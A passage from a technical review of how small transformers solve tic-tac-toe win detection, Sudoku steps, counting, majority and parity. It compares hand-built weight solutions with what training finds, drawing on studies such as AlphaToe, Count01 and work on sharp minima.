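Players alternate, so the moves of the player who has just moved are the latest move, the one two places before it, and so on back to the start. An attention head can select these moves if the embedding of each position contains +1 for odd-numbered moves and −1 for even-numbered ones, and the attention score between two positions is 10 times the product of these values. The player's own moves then score 10 and the opponent's score −10, so the opponent's moves get almost no weight after the softmax. If the player holds k squares, each gets a weight of 1/k. The head's output has one slot for each square of the board, with 1/k in the slots of the player's squares and 0 in the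 rest.

The MLP has eight units, one for each line. A unit adds the three slots of its line, subtracts 2.5/k, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A complete line totals 3/k, so its unit outputs 0.5/k, while a line with two of the player's squares totals 2/k, so its unit outputs 0.

For instance, in the game 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, the last player holds squares 1, 2 and 3, so k is 3. The top row totals 1, which is above the threshold of 0.83. If the third move had been 9 instead of 3, the top row would have totalled 0.67 and no unit would have fired.

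The threshold has to change with k because of attention dilution. A player with three squares, two of them on the same line, produces a total of 0.67 for that line. A player with five squares and a complete line produces only 0.6, so no fixed threshold can accept 0.6 and reject 0.67. The number of moves determines k, so the position embedding can include 1/k in another slot, and the residual stream carries it past the attention head to the MLP.

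In the last step, the output weights can multiply the sum of the units by 100 to get the logit for "won", and give "not won" a constant logit of 5. Since k is never more than 5, a win gives "won" a logit of at least 10 and a probability of at least 99.3%. Without a win, the logits are 0 and 5, so "not won" has a probability of about 99.3%.

When the player holds exactly three squares, a much smaller detector gives the same answers. Label the squares with a magic square:

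| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Three different labels add up to 15 exactly when their squares form a line. The attention head can therefore average the labels in a single slot, and two MLP units can measure how far the average is above or below 5. In the first proof above, the labels of each win total 15, while those of the non-wins {1, 2, 9} and {3, 7, 8} total 17 and 13. This detector breaks down when the player holds a fourth square, because the extra label changes the average. On games of five or six moves, it always agrees with the eight-unit detector, even though its head and MLP compute quite different things.

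Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, describe the same division of labour as in the eight-unit detector. In their introductory example, attention adds the vectors for two words, and one MLP unit per word pair fires if both words are present. "Receive" and "present" lead to "happy", while "receive" and "punishment" lead to "sad". Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found something similar in a trained Sudoku network. Its last MLP has neurons that each detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit left.

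In Shin and Matzinger's main task, a model reads a sequence of categories and outputs a number that depends on each neighbouring pair. They set weights by hand to solve it in three ways. In the first, attention adds the current category to twice the previous one, and the MLP has a unit for every possible pair. An improved version also combines neighbours but needs fewer MLP units. In the third, the match between query and key is itself a lookup table for pairs, so attention performs the logic. A single head can do this because one member of each pair is always the current token, whereas recognising a line of three requires two earlier moves to interact.

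Shin and Matzinger then trained one-layer models on sequences of 50 tokens with ten categories. Models steered towards bringing neighbours together reached a much lower error than a model steered towards doing the logic in attention. An unconstrained model did best, and they think this is because it combined two of the hand-built solutions. The models' attention had no softmax, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary transformers. Still, it suggests that a trained network may use a mixture of hand-built solutions rather than only one.

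### What trained networks do with lines

Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a much larger network to name the winner of a tic-tac-toe game. They started from BERT, Google's language model with 12 layers and about 109 million parameters, and gave it each board as a line of text, row by row. It reached 100% accuracy, but there are only 958 legal final positions, few enough that a network of this size could memorise them.

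Ballout and colleagues looked at the network's attention weights to see how it recognised a win. When the winner had filled a horizontal line, the network attended to the winning squares. When the line was vertical or diagonal, it did not single out the winning squares, though it mostly attended to some of the winner's squares. They suggest that flattening the board into text makes columns and diagonals harder for the network to recognise, and they present the result as a limitation of attention analysis.

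The eight-unit detector suggests another explanation for the missing marks on columns. Its attention goes equally to all the squares of the player who has just moved, whichever line they form, and the MLP then checks for a completed line. When the player wins with three squares, a picture of the attention weights marks only the winning line, but when the player wins with five, it marks two irrelevant squares just as strongly. A network can therefore recognise a winning line perfectly even if its attention doesn't single that line out. This doesn't prove that BERT works in the same way, and its special treatment of horizontal lines suggests that it doesn't do so exactly. But the missing marks are poor evidence that BERT has difficulty with columns.

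Smaller networks trained on very few boards seem to have relied partly on additive evidence. *The Geometry of Logic* (Lopes, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs to detect whether X had won. The training set had 76 boards, made up of ten final positions and their rotations and reflections. The input included a token for each of the eight lines that identified its squares, so the networks did not have to learn which squares form a line. They averaged 80.9% accuracy on 882 other boards.

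Lopes and colleagues then counted the Xs, Os and blanks in the centre, corners and edges, and compared these counts between winning and non-winning boards in the training set. The differences give an additive score, a possible shortcut that cannot be right for every board. They assembled a test set of 224 boards, half of them wins, on which this score was wrong. Accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

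Another network trained on the same examples did well on these boards, which suggests that the boards weren't simply harder. Lopes and colleagues designed its architecture to keep the information that directs attention separate from the data that attention moves. Its accuracy was 98.2% on the ordinary test boards and 94.6% on the misleading ones. The transformers' accuracy most likely dropped because square counts had influenced their answers. An MLP makes a proper win detector possible, but ten boards were evidently not enough for training to find one reliably.

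The nearest trained counterpart to row completion comes from Sudoku. *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers* (Nam, Abdool and colleagues, 2022) uses a 6 × 6 version of the puzzle, in which every row, column and 2 × 3 box must contain each of six digits once. One of its tasks, "full house", applies when five of the six cells in a row, column or box are filled, so the last digit is certain. The transformers had three layers, each with eight heads and an MLP.

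The networks reached ceiling accuracy on this task, but its form was easier than the tic-tac-toe version. The prompt named the empty cell, the row, column or box to inspect, and a candidate digit. The network then went through the other five cells, wrote down whether each was filled, and answered yes or no. It checked a proposed answer step by step, whereas the tables above have to produce the missing square in a single pass. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Algorithmic Reasoning Through Curriculum Learning*, a workshop version of the study, mentions that the networks also learned to predict the candidate digit, which is closer to row completion, but gives no accuracy for this.

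The written steps helped on a harder task, "hidden single". In this task, other cells in the row, column or box may be empty, and the network has to check that none of them could hold the digit. Networks that wrote out the check for each cell solved 99.9% of new puzzles, compared with 87.8% for networks that answered straight after the prompt. Nam and colleagues conclude that a single pass is not enough to learn the strategy, at least from the 50,000 puzzles they used, though hand-set weights for the same three layers might do better.

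They also tested whether the networks applied the rule equally everywhere. The designer of a hand-built table can write one entry for all four corners, but a trained network has to learn each case or learn that the cases are alike. Networks trained only on hidden-single puzzles in four of the six rows did little better than chance on the other two. They did much better when training also included full-house puzzles and "naked single" puzzles from the whole grid. In a naked single, the network checks whether a digit already appears in a cell's row, column or box. With this training, the networks could solve hidden singles in new rows, and even in columns when none of their hidden-single training had involved columns.

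New digits were harder. When two of the six digits were never the candidate in hidden-single training, accuracy on those digits generally stayed near 50%, even though the naked-single puzzles had covered them. The networks went through the right cells but made mistakes on the empty ones. In one example, the network attended to a 3 that ruled out the candidate digit 3, but when every digit in the puzzle was raised by one, it did not attend to the 4 in the same place.

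Nam and colleagues traced this to the format of the prompts. The candidate digit came at a different place in the naked-single prompt, and the networks had learned to read it from a fixed position. Padding the shorter prompt to line up the digits, and adding extra checks to match the length of the other tasks, raised accuracy on the new digits to 94.4%. Switching to a position encoding that depends only on the distance between tokens raised it to 95.5% without padding.

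## What training produces on tic-tac-toe

AlphaToe is a small transformer that learned tic-tac-toe from lists of moves. Its author described it in a July 2025 blog post. The network has one layer, with eight attention heads of 32 dimensions each and an MLP of 512 units. It had to learn both to predict which moves are legal and to recognise when a game is over.

The author trained it with soft targets, which spread the probability over all the legal moves, as in the set complement task. The alternative is to use one randomly drawn legal move as the target, which makes training noisier. Suppose a network has seen one move and correctly gives each of the eight free squares a probability of 1/8. A soft target would leave its logits unchanged, but a single drawn move would push that move's logit up in proportion to 7/8 and the other seven down in proportion to 1/8 each. Zsámboki and colleagues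 trained their networks on drawn moves, as developers of language models do. The noise is worst early in the game, when most squares are free, and they found that averaging the weights over many training steps can help.

AlphaToe used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The trained network made no illegal moves and recognised every finished game.

How much this proves depends on how new the test games were. No finished game is the beginning of another, so if the split is by game, the complete move list of a test game never appears in training, and the network can't pass by memorising move lists. But the same final board can arise from many move orders, from 12 (3! × 2!) for a five-move win to 2,880 for a draw. If the split is also random, the chance that all 12 orders of a given five-move win end up in the test set is about 4 in a billion. The network has therefore almost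 certainly seen every final board during training, and the test shows that it can ignore the order of the moves. The test doesn't rule out a memorised list of boards. There are 942 won boards and only 512 MLP units, so the network can't have a separate unit for each, but that rules out only the simplest kind of list.

The network could make no illegal moves and still give some free squares more probability than others, although the soft targets push it toward an even spread.

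### Taken squares come first

AlphaToe learned to avoid repeated moves before anything else. This may be because the skill matters at nearly every step. The 255,168 possible games contain about 2.1 million moves in total, and only 12% of those moves end a game. After every other move, the network has to identify which squares are free.

Removing attention from the trained network stopped it from avoiding taken squares, except for the square that had just been played. It could not have avoided the earlier squares, because only attention moves information between tokens. The exception is informative because it shows that AlphaToe can suppress the latest move without attention.

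The hand-built free-square model behaves similarly. Its direct path lowers the latest move's score by 1, so without attention that square has a probability of 4.4% and each of the other eight has 12%. AlphaToe's suppression may pass through its MLP as well as the direct path, since the MLP also receives the latest move's embedding.

The hand-built model needs one head with eight value dimensions, while AlphaToe's eight heads have 256 dimensions in total. If all eight heads attended evenly, their tables could be added together, and a single sufficiently wide head could do everything they do. Extra heads make a difference only if they attend to different things.

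### Telling the players apart

The author examined one of the eight heads, head 1, in detail. It attends evenly to all moves until move 5, when a win first becomes possible. From then on, its attention depends on which player made each move.

This fits what the task requires. During the first four moves, the correct prediction depends only on which squares are taken, so training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing the players. From move 5, the correct prediction also depends on whether three squares in a line belong to the same player. The hand-built win detector distinguishes the players from the first move onward only because a single rule for the whole game was easier to write.

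AlphaToe's position embeddings separate odd from even moves, and therefore the two players, as the hand-built detector's do with a single slot.

A singular value decomposition of head 1's query matrix splits it into separate channels, each reading one direction in the residual stream, and ranks them by strength. The strongest channel picks out late moves and separates them by player, which would explain the head's change of behaviour. Early in the game, the channel's input is small, so the attention scores are nearly equal. Later, it produces one kind of query after an odd move and another after an even one. For those queries to work, the keys must also distinguish the players, including for the opening moves, since any of the player's squares may be part of the winning line.

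The separation took shape well after training began, and the post follows it from epoch 350 to epoch 600 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This timing is consistent with the network first learning to avoid taken squares and then telling the players apart with a head that had previously attended evenly. The author apparently trained the network only once, so another starting point might change the order of learning or the arrangement of heads. Transformers trained on Othello also seem to favour a division by player. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes their boards in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

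The post wrongly states that 50% of won games end on the "8th move". *Number of tic-tac-toe games won after n plays* (Bottomley, 2001) lists the exact numbers of wins, and Feronato (2010), in *Tic Tac Toe Artificial Intelligence*, got the same numbers with a short program that also counted the draws.

| Last move of the game | Games won | Share of all wins | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,440 | 0.7% | 0 |
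| 6 | 5,328 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 7 | 47,952 | 22.9% | 0 |
| 8 | 72,576 | 34.7% | 0 |
| 9 | 81,792 | 39.1% | 46,080 |

The eighth move ends 35% of won games and the ninth ends 39%. The 50% figure is right for the ninth move if draws are included, since 127,872 of all 255,168 games end there. The post may have numbered moves from zero, as programmers often do, and used the share of all games instead of won games.

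The mistake barely affects the explanation. About 97% of wins come on move 7 or later, so learning to separate the players is still most useful late in the game. But the correct figure makes the result on finished games a little less impressive. In half of all games, a network can detect the end just by counting nine moves, though it can't determine the winner from the count.

### One head could do both jobs

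AlphaToe seems to divide the work in the same way as the hand-built win detector, with attention sorting the squares by player and the MLP checking for a completed line. The post's evidence is mostly about the attention step. A single attention head can't recognise wins, as the previous section proved, but several heads together might do part of the checking. Finding MLP units that respond to particular lines would settle how closely the MLP's role matches the hand-built version.

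The hand-built solutions for the two jobs conflict if they share a head. The free-square model needs some attention on every taken square, but the win detector's head gives almost none to the opponent's squares. A model that relied on that head alone would fail to register those squares as taken and might play on one.

Reducing the win detector's attention scores from 10 and −10 to about 0.35 and −0.35 resolves the conflict by giving each of the opponent's squares half as much weight as each of the player's own. In the game 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, the last player's squares 1, 2 and 3 then have a weight of 0.25 each, and the opponent's squares 4 and 5 have 0.125 each.

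This is enough for both jobs:

- **Free squares.** The output weights subtract 60 times a square's weight from its score. Free squares stay at 0, while the taken ones fall to −15 or −7.5. Even after eight moves, when attention is most diluted, every taken square is at least 5 logits below the free one.
- **Wins.** The top row has a total weight of 0.75. A line with two of the player's squares and one of the opponent's would have 0.625, so a threshold of 0.6875 tells them apart. As before, the threshold has to change with the number of moves.

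One head and eight MLP units are therefore enough to do everything AlphaToe does, if the position embedding also marks the ninth move as the end of the game. AlphaToe has eight heads and 512 units. These larger counts are weak evidence that its solution is more complicated, because a network can leave much of its capacity unused or spread one computation over many units. Removing heads and units one at a time would better show how many it needs.

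### Testing the player direction

The post shows that head 1 separates the players and that the network recognises wins, but it doesn't show that recognising wins depends on this separation. The author did not intervene on the player direction, for example by deleting it from the queries or reversing its sign.

For example, the hand-built detector attends evenly to all moves if its player signal is removed. In the game 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, each square then has a weight of 0.2, and the completed top row totals 0.6. This is below the threshold of 0.83, so the detector misses the win, and it would miss every other win for the same reason.

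Reversing the signal makes the head attend to the opponent's squares instead of the player's own. In the game 2, 4, 9, 5, 1, which nobody has won, the opponent's squares 4 and 5 then have a weight of 0.5 each, so the middle row totals 1 and the detector reports a false win. If AlphaToe works like the detector, deleting the direction should cause missed wins and reversing it should cause some false ones. If AlphaToe's answers stayed the same, another of its eight heads would probably be supplying the information.

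An experiment on larger networks shows why this test is worth doing. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and gave the models each board as text. They then looked for directions inside the networks that separated boards by whose turn it was, the stage of the game and the strategic situation.

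Before this training, the largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already had a direction halfway through the network that clearly encoded whose turn it was. Steering the trained network along that direction did not change its moves, whereas random changes of the same size disrupted them. The model therefore did not compute its moves from that direction.

Nagar and Tan used activation patching to find the decision much later in the network. They took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its internal state at the point of answering with the state from the other. With this patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs. It chose that move in 10 pairs without a patch and in 12 with a patch from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

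AlphaToe's player direction is more likely to matter than the one in the middle of Qwen. AlphaToe's is part of the query matrix in the network's only attention layer, so changing it must change where head 1 attends. It is still unknown whether the MLP relies on head 1 to detect a win.

### From legal moves to good ones

AlphaToe predicts all legal moves equally, including terrible ones. Nagar and Tan also trained their models to choose the best move, using labels from a program that searched the game to the end. After training, the models' accuracy ranged from 27% to 76%. Before training, it ranged from 0.4% to 8% even when the researchers forced the models to use the required answer format, so most of the gain did not come from learning the format.

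These models learned in a different order from AlphaToe. At the first checkpoint, after 300 training steps, they already recognised 97.8% of finished games, while their choice of moves improved gradually. They were language models with a great deal of earlier training, and they received a description of the whole board, whereas AlphaToe was trained from scratch and had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

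Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning mostly changed how prominent information already in the models was. Both before and after training, a simple classifier could read whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly from the middle layer. Its scores for the strategic situation and the board's symmetry class were lower, and training changed them by no more than 0.005. The models also treated equivalent boards inconsistently. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only 57.7% of the time on unfamiliar boards and 56.7% on boards they had trained on.

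For this last comparison, Nagar and Tan used a stricter split than a random one. They kept all eight rotations and reflections of each board in the same set, so no test board was a rotated or reflected copy of a training board. Splitting AlphaToe's data the same way would show whether it recognises lines or only remembers finished boards. The result could depend heavily on the amount of training data. The transformers that Lopes and colleagues trained on 76 boards reached only 81% on win detection, whereas 80% of all possible games would be about 204,000.

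The input format also changes what a network has to learn. When Nagar and Tan replaced the verbal description of the board with a text diagram, their best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. In an earlier experiment, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) trained a sequence predictor on games written as a series of complete boards. The input window held exactly three boards, so at least two were always fully visible and the predictor could work out whose turn it was. In AlphaToe's list of moves, the numbering alone shows whose turn it is, but the network's attention has to gather the played squares from the list.

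A network that receives the board directly does not need attention. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) describes a hand-set feed-forward network of this kind with 15,781 parameters. Garrido Merchán checked it against every possible sequence of replies and found that it never loses, whether it moves first or second.

The network's basic units, like those in the hand-built win detector, respond only when several conditions hold at once. The network uses them to check each possible move against a list of priorities: win, block a win, create a fork (two threats at once), block a fork, then take the centre, an opposite corner, any corner or a side. Each priority adds a score large enough that the lower ones can never outweigh it, and taken squares receive an even larger penalty.

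These rules are not quite enough for perfect play. Of the 4,520 positions in which the game is still going, 80 need an exception, and the network has a separate unit for each one that detects the position and sets the move. So even a perfect hand-built player contains a small memorised table. Finding some memorised positions in an equally strong trained network would not show that it had failed to learn the rules for the rest.

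## Counting and majority: solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

AlphaToe found a working solution to a task that a person can also solve by hand. But for some counting tasks, a person can write down a very small solution, while training from a random start either fails to find it or finds a different one.

### A counting task with a one-number solution

Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language called Count01. Each string contains 0s, 1s and 2s in any order, followed by an equals sign, the answer and an end token. The answer is 4 if there are more 1s than 0s, and 5 otherwise. The 2s don't affect the answer. After "1120=", for example, the model has to output 4 and then the end token. One passage of the paper swaps the two answers, but the definition and the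 hand-built weights both match the version described here.

The hand-built solution has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It embeds each token as a single number, and the token's query, key and value are all equal to that number. The number is N for the token 0, N + 1 for 1, 1 for the equals sign, N² for 4 and 5, and 0 for every other token. Any large enough N works, and here N = 10.

At the equals sign the query is 1, which makes the attention scores equal to the embeddings: 10 for each 0, 11 for each 1 and 0 for each 2. After the softmax, a 1 has e (about 2.72) times the weight of a 0, and a 2 has almost none. If there are n₀ 0s and n₁ 1s, the head's output is very close to

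10 + 2.72 n₁ / (n₀ + 2.72 n₁).

The head's output rises with the share of 1s and equals 10.73 when the two counts are the same, so the output layer only needs a threshold at that value. For "000010=" the output is 10.35 and the answer is 5. When the last token is 4 or 5, its query is 100 and it attends almost entirely to itself. The head then outputs about 100, which makes the output layer end the string.

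The solution works, but by a narrow margin. When the input has 101 ones and 100 zeros, the head's output is only 0.002 above the threshold. With the paper's output weights, the right answer then gets a probability of about 14%, barely ahead of six other tokens. The attention scores are also extreme. For example, the score of a 4 attending to itself is 10,000.

A solution this small needs none of this, because constant attention also works if the embeddings are +1 for the token 1, −1 for the token 0, 10 for the two answers and 0 for everything else. At the equals sign, the head outputs (n₁ − n₀)/s, where s is the number of tokens so far, and the sign of this value gives the answer. After an answer, the direct path carries the 10 to the output, which triggers the end token.

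### Training the small model

Zsámboki and colleagues trained many one-head models to see how often such a head appears. The head always had one dimension, as in the hand-built solution, but the embedding width varied. To judge a head, they fitted a new linear separator to its output and counted how many test strings the separator classified correctly. Training strings had at most 100 zeros and 100 ones, while test strings had 151 to 200 of each, so a good head had to work on strings longer than those in training.

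| Embedding dimensions | Models trained | Heads with at least 98% | Perfect heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100 | 74% | 17% |
| 16 | 100 | 54% | 11% |
| 8 | 100 | 48% | 9% |
| 4 | 100 | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 650 | 0.6% | 0% |

Training can therefore find a head of one dimension, but none of 650 attempts with one-dimensional embeddings produced a perfect one. The paper concludes that gradient descent cannot find a solution with such embeddings. AdderBoard is a reason for caution about that conclusion, because later entrants trained adders far smaller than the size at which earlier entrants had got stuck.

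One likely reason for the difficulty is that a single number determines both how much attention a token gets and what the token contributes, so training can't adjust one without changing the other. With more dimensions, attention can depend on one direction and the contribution on another.

Adding heads did not help. With two-dimensional embeddings, 1.7% of heads trained alone were perfect, compared with 0.2% of heads trained in groups of 64.

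### Good heads that score 50%

For the rest of their study, Zsámboki and colleagues used a larger model with 32 embedding dimensions and 16 heads of two dimensions each. It reached almost perfect accuracy nearly every time. They wanted to know whether each head counts separately or the heads count jointly.

About half the heads classify more than 98% of test strings correctly with a newly fitted separator. About 40% of heads are close to guessing, and a few are in between. With the model's own output layer instead, and all other heads switched off, every head but one scores 50%. Groups of three or four heads are enough for nearly perfect separation, but the model's own output layer needs all 16 for perfect accuracy.

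The two measures disagree because each head has a strong bias towards one of the answers. Suppose head A adds 3.1 to the score for the answer 4 when there are more 1s and 2.9 when there are not, and head B always adds 3 to the score for the answer 5. Together they are always right, by a margin of 0.1. With head B switched off, the model answers 4 every time and is right on about half the strings. But a new separator with a threshold of 3 can still recover the right answer from head A's output every time.

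Zsámboki and colleagues trace these biases to the end token. The end token must score lower than the right answer at the equals sign, then higher than every other token after the answer. Within a single head, the scores for 4, 5 and the end token stay in nearly the same order, but they shift in favour of the end token after an answer. The output layer combines the heads so that their biases roughly cancel at the equals sign and the end token scores highest one step later. Training the same model on the answer alone would test this explanation, since the biases should then shrink.

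Switching off parts of a network is a standard way to find out what each part does. Half of the heads in this model count very well, but a researcher who tested each head by switching off all the others would conclude that almost none of them can count.

Good and bad heads differ in where they attend. At the equals sign, the good heads give 0s and 1s roughly equal attention and give 2s less than a tenth as much. Some bad heads attend almost only to 0s, and others attend to the 2s and so count the noise. When Zsámboki and colleagues removed the attention to 2s by hand and kept the ratio of attention between 0s and 1s anywhere from 0.1 to 10, all the heads became nearly perfect. The bad heads had learned usable values and lacked only the right attention pattern.

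The constant-attention solution instead attends to the 2s, which are noise, as much as to anything else. It gives them a value halfway between those of 0 and 1, so they don't push the result toward either.

### Majority: a different attention pattern

Majority is the same task without the noise and the end token. The goal is to determine whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1s. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith published a hand-built solution in 2022. Its head averages the bits with constant attention, and a classifier checks whether the average is above one half.

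In *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, Elimadi (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head network to see whether it would find this solution. The network has one-dimensional embeddings and no position information, MLP or direct path. Every token attends to the whole string, and the network averages the head's outputs over all positions before classifying the result. Four learned numbers fully determine the attention, so a researcher can read the solution from the weights.

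None of the ten copies ended up with constant attention. In all of them, the attention score was about +0.55 between equal bits and −0.55 between different ones. The difference is 1.10, and e^1.10 is about 3, so each bit gives about three times as much attention to an equal bit as to a different one. Elimadi calls this clustering.

Clustering still gives the right answer, for example, with six 1s and five 0s. The scores imply that the embeddings of the two bits are equal and opposite, say +1 and −1. At a position with a 1, the head's output is (3 × 6 − 5)/(3 × 6 + 5), or 0.565. At a position with a 0, it is (6 − 3 × 5)/(6 + 3 × 5), or −0.429. The average over all eleven positions is 0.113, which is 25% larger than the 1/11, or 0.091, that constant attention gives.

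Elimadi leaves open why training arrives at clustering, but the same calculation suggests an answer. If r is the ratio of attention to equal and to different bits, the output for a nearly even vote is proportional to

(2r² + 8r − 2) / (r + 1)².

This is 2 for constant attention, where r = 1, and reaches its maximum of 2.5 at r = 3. Training produced a gap of 1.10, which matches the natural logarithm of 3. Training seems to have adjusted the attention to make close votes as clear as possible, although the formula doesn't explain how it did so.

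The formula also shows how little the attention pattern matters in this network. If r becomes very large, each bit attends only to its own kind, and the value returns to 2, as with constant attention. Every 1 then outputs +1, every 0 outputs −1, and averaging over the positions does the counting. This attention pattern looks nothing like constant attention, yet the network's output is identical on every string that contains both bits. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether training finds constant attention when the head has to do the counting by itself, as in Count01.

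Elimadi also trained networks with "saturated" attention, which splits the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith used this kind of attention in their theory. With 1,000 training strings, only five of ten copies succeeded, but with 10,000 or more, training became reliable. Elimadi counts one successful copy, with a gap of only 0.09, as the only one that came near the hand-built solution. But saturated attention turns any positive gap into complete clustering, so this copy's attention was no closer to constant than the others'.

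### Optimizer and width

Performance on majority depended heavily on the optimizer. With one-dimensional embeddings, AdamW learned the task from strings of length 11 and scored 100% on strings of length 301 in all ten runs, while plain SGD did no better than chance. SGD needed at least 15 dimensions to learn anything, and its accuracy levelled off near 95% even with 1,024 dimensions.

The network that scored 95% after training with SGD may have learned to count, but with a slightly wrong threshold. Of all strings of length 301, 4.6% have exactly 151 1s, the smallest possible majority. A network whose threshold was one token too high would get only these strings wrong and score about 95%.

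Elimadi suggests that Adam succeeds because it adapts the step size for each weight, which helps when the scores for equal and different bits have to move in opposite directions. But SGD may simply have needed larger steps or more time. The default settings were a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 passes through the data, and SGD often needs a higher learning rate than Adam. Unless Elimadi tuned the rate for each optimizer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

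Width had opposite effects in the two studies. In Count01, wider embeddings made success much more likely. In majority, AdamW was perfect up to 52 dimensions and then became unreliable, averaging 88% at 512 dimensions and 73.5% at 1,024, where six of ten runs failed. A learning rate that suits one dimension may be too high for a thousand, so this result has the same weakness as the comparison with SGD.

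The two studies also got different results with one-dimensional embeddings, which worked in all ten runs on majority but never produced a perfect head in 650 runs on Count01. In Count01, the embedding must also represent the 2s, the equals sign and the end token with a single number each, and the head cannot rely on averaging over positions to do the counting. Whether training finds a solution of a given size evidently depends on details of the task that hardly affect whether such a solution exists.

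### Ties in the training data

A string of even length can contain equal numbers of 1s and 0s. Majority has no natural answer for such a tie, and Elimadi labelled ties 0. To find out how much ties matter, Elimadi trained networks on five kinds of data and tested them on strings of length 100.

| Training strings | Ties | Share of the two labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | 50/50 | 95.5% |
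| Even length, random | about 22% | 61/39 | 70.9% |
| Even length, ties removed | 0% | 50/50 | 95.8% |
| Even length, extra ties | 30% | 50/50 | 54.5% |
| Even length, ties removed | 0% | 35/65 | 95.8% |

This is a well-controlled comparison. Even length does no harm without ties, and neither does an uneven mix of labels. (If the test strings were random, about 8% of them were ties themselves, which would account for most of the errors in the best rows.)

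Elimadi measured a gap of about 1.10 after ordinary training on even lengths too, so clustering did form there. This contradicts Elimadi's explanation that ties prevent clustering because they give training no push towards it.

A misplaced threshold explains the numbers better. At length 12, where 22% of random strings are ties, the network must answer 0 for six 1s and 1 for seven. The natural threshold is halfway between, at 6.5 out of 12, or 54%. This is correct for every string of length 12, but at length 100 it gives the wrong answer when 51 to 54 of the digits are 1s. These strings make up 28% of random strings, so accuracy would be 72%, close to the measured 70.9%. Extra ties would push the threshold up towards seven out of 12, where accuracy would be 58%. On this account, the network learned a rule from its training data that fits that data but doesn't carry over to longer strings.

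A hand-built solution can avoid the problem by making the threshold depend on the length n. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, set it at 1/2 + 1/(2n) and use the position encoding to supply the second term. That is slightly too high, since the fraction for two 1s out of three equals the threshold, but 1/2 + 1/(4n) works for every length. Elimadi's network has no position information, so it can't make this adjustment.

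### Parity: a solution that is hard to hit

Parity asks whether the number of 1s is odd. It is the classic case of a function that transformers can represent but rarely learn. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer for it in 2022. For a string with k 1s, it works as follows:

1. A head with constant attention computes k/n, where n is the number of tokens, including a special one at the start.
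2. Each position i has i/n in its embedding. The MLP compares this with k/n and produces a signal only at position k. It does so with three units that add up to max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), divided by n. The sum before dividing is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether position k is odd or even.

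For the string 101, k is 2, so the signal appears at position 2 and the answer is "even". The transformer made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits, though its final score shrinks with the square of the length. At 1,000 tokens, the score is at most about 0.000002 unless a normalisation step enlarges it.

Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same layers, heads and position encodings, and none learned parity. They tried many other settings without success. To see why, they varied the one weight that computes k/n in the hand-built solution. If k is 500 and this weight is 0.2% too large, the signal lands at position 501 and the answer flips. The loss therefore swings up and down rapidly as the weight changes, and gradient descent has no slope to follow towards the correct value.

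One fragile solution doesn't prove that all solutions are fragile, but *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a general argument. It uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity on n bits this is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it grows only like the square root of n, because in most strings the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by too much for one flip to change the answer. Hahn and Rofin proved that when strings are long, any transformer whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to n must sit in a sharp minimum, where a tiny random change to its weights greatly changes its output.

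They tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Some runs did learn parity, and their solutions were sharper for longer strings. Solutions for majority were far less sharp and hardly changed with length. In 39 successful parity runs at length 25, sharpness rose suddenly just as the loss fell.

The theorem describes the loss landscape but not how training moves through it. It is also about very long strings and transformers in which every token sees the whole input. Still, it distinguishes parity from the other tasks in this section. It does not imply a sharp minimum for majority, so when SGD struggles with majority, something else must be the cause.

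Changing the data can reduce the sharpness. Hahn and Rofin also trained a model to write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, and sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

A hand-built solution is a poor guide to how sharp a solution has to be. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) hard-coded a transformer for sums of small parities, each over one to five bits, and trained others on the same functions. The hard-coded weights were about 100 times sharper than the trained ones and about 100 times larger by the usual measure of overall size. One trained network resembled the hard-coded one. Its attention picked out the bits of two of its three parities, and its MLP went up and down like an odd-even function. They stress that such close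 matches are rare.

Sharpness may not be the only obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses parity in tree tensor networks, a different kind of model that combines its inputs in pairs. These networks have no false minima where training on parity could get stuck, at least among solutions with the smallest weights. But from a point where the network has half learned the task, every downhill path has order at least n/2. Roughly, this means the loss at first falls only as a very high power of the distance moved, so the slope is almost zero in every direction.

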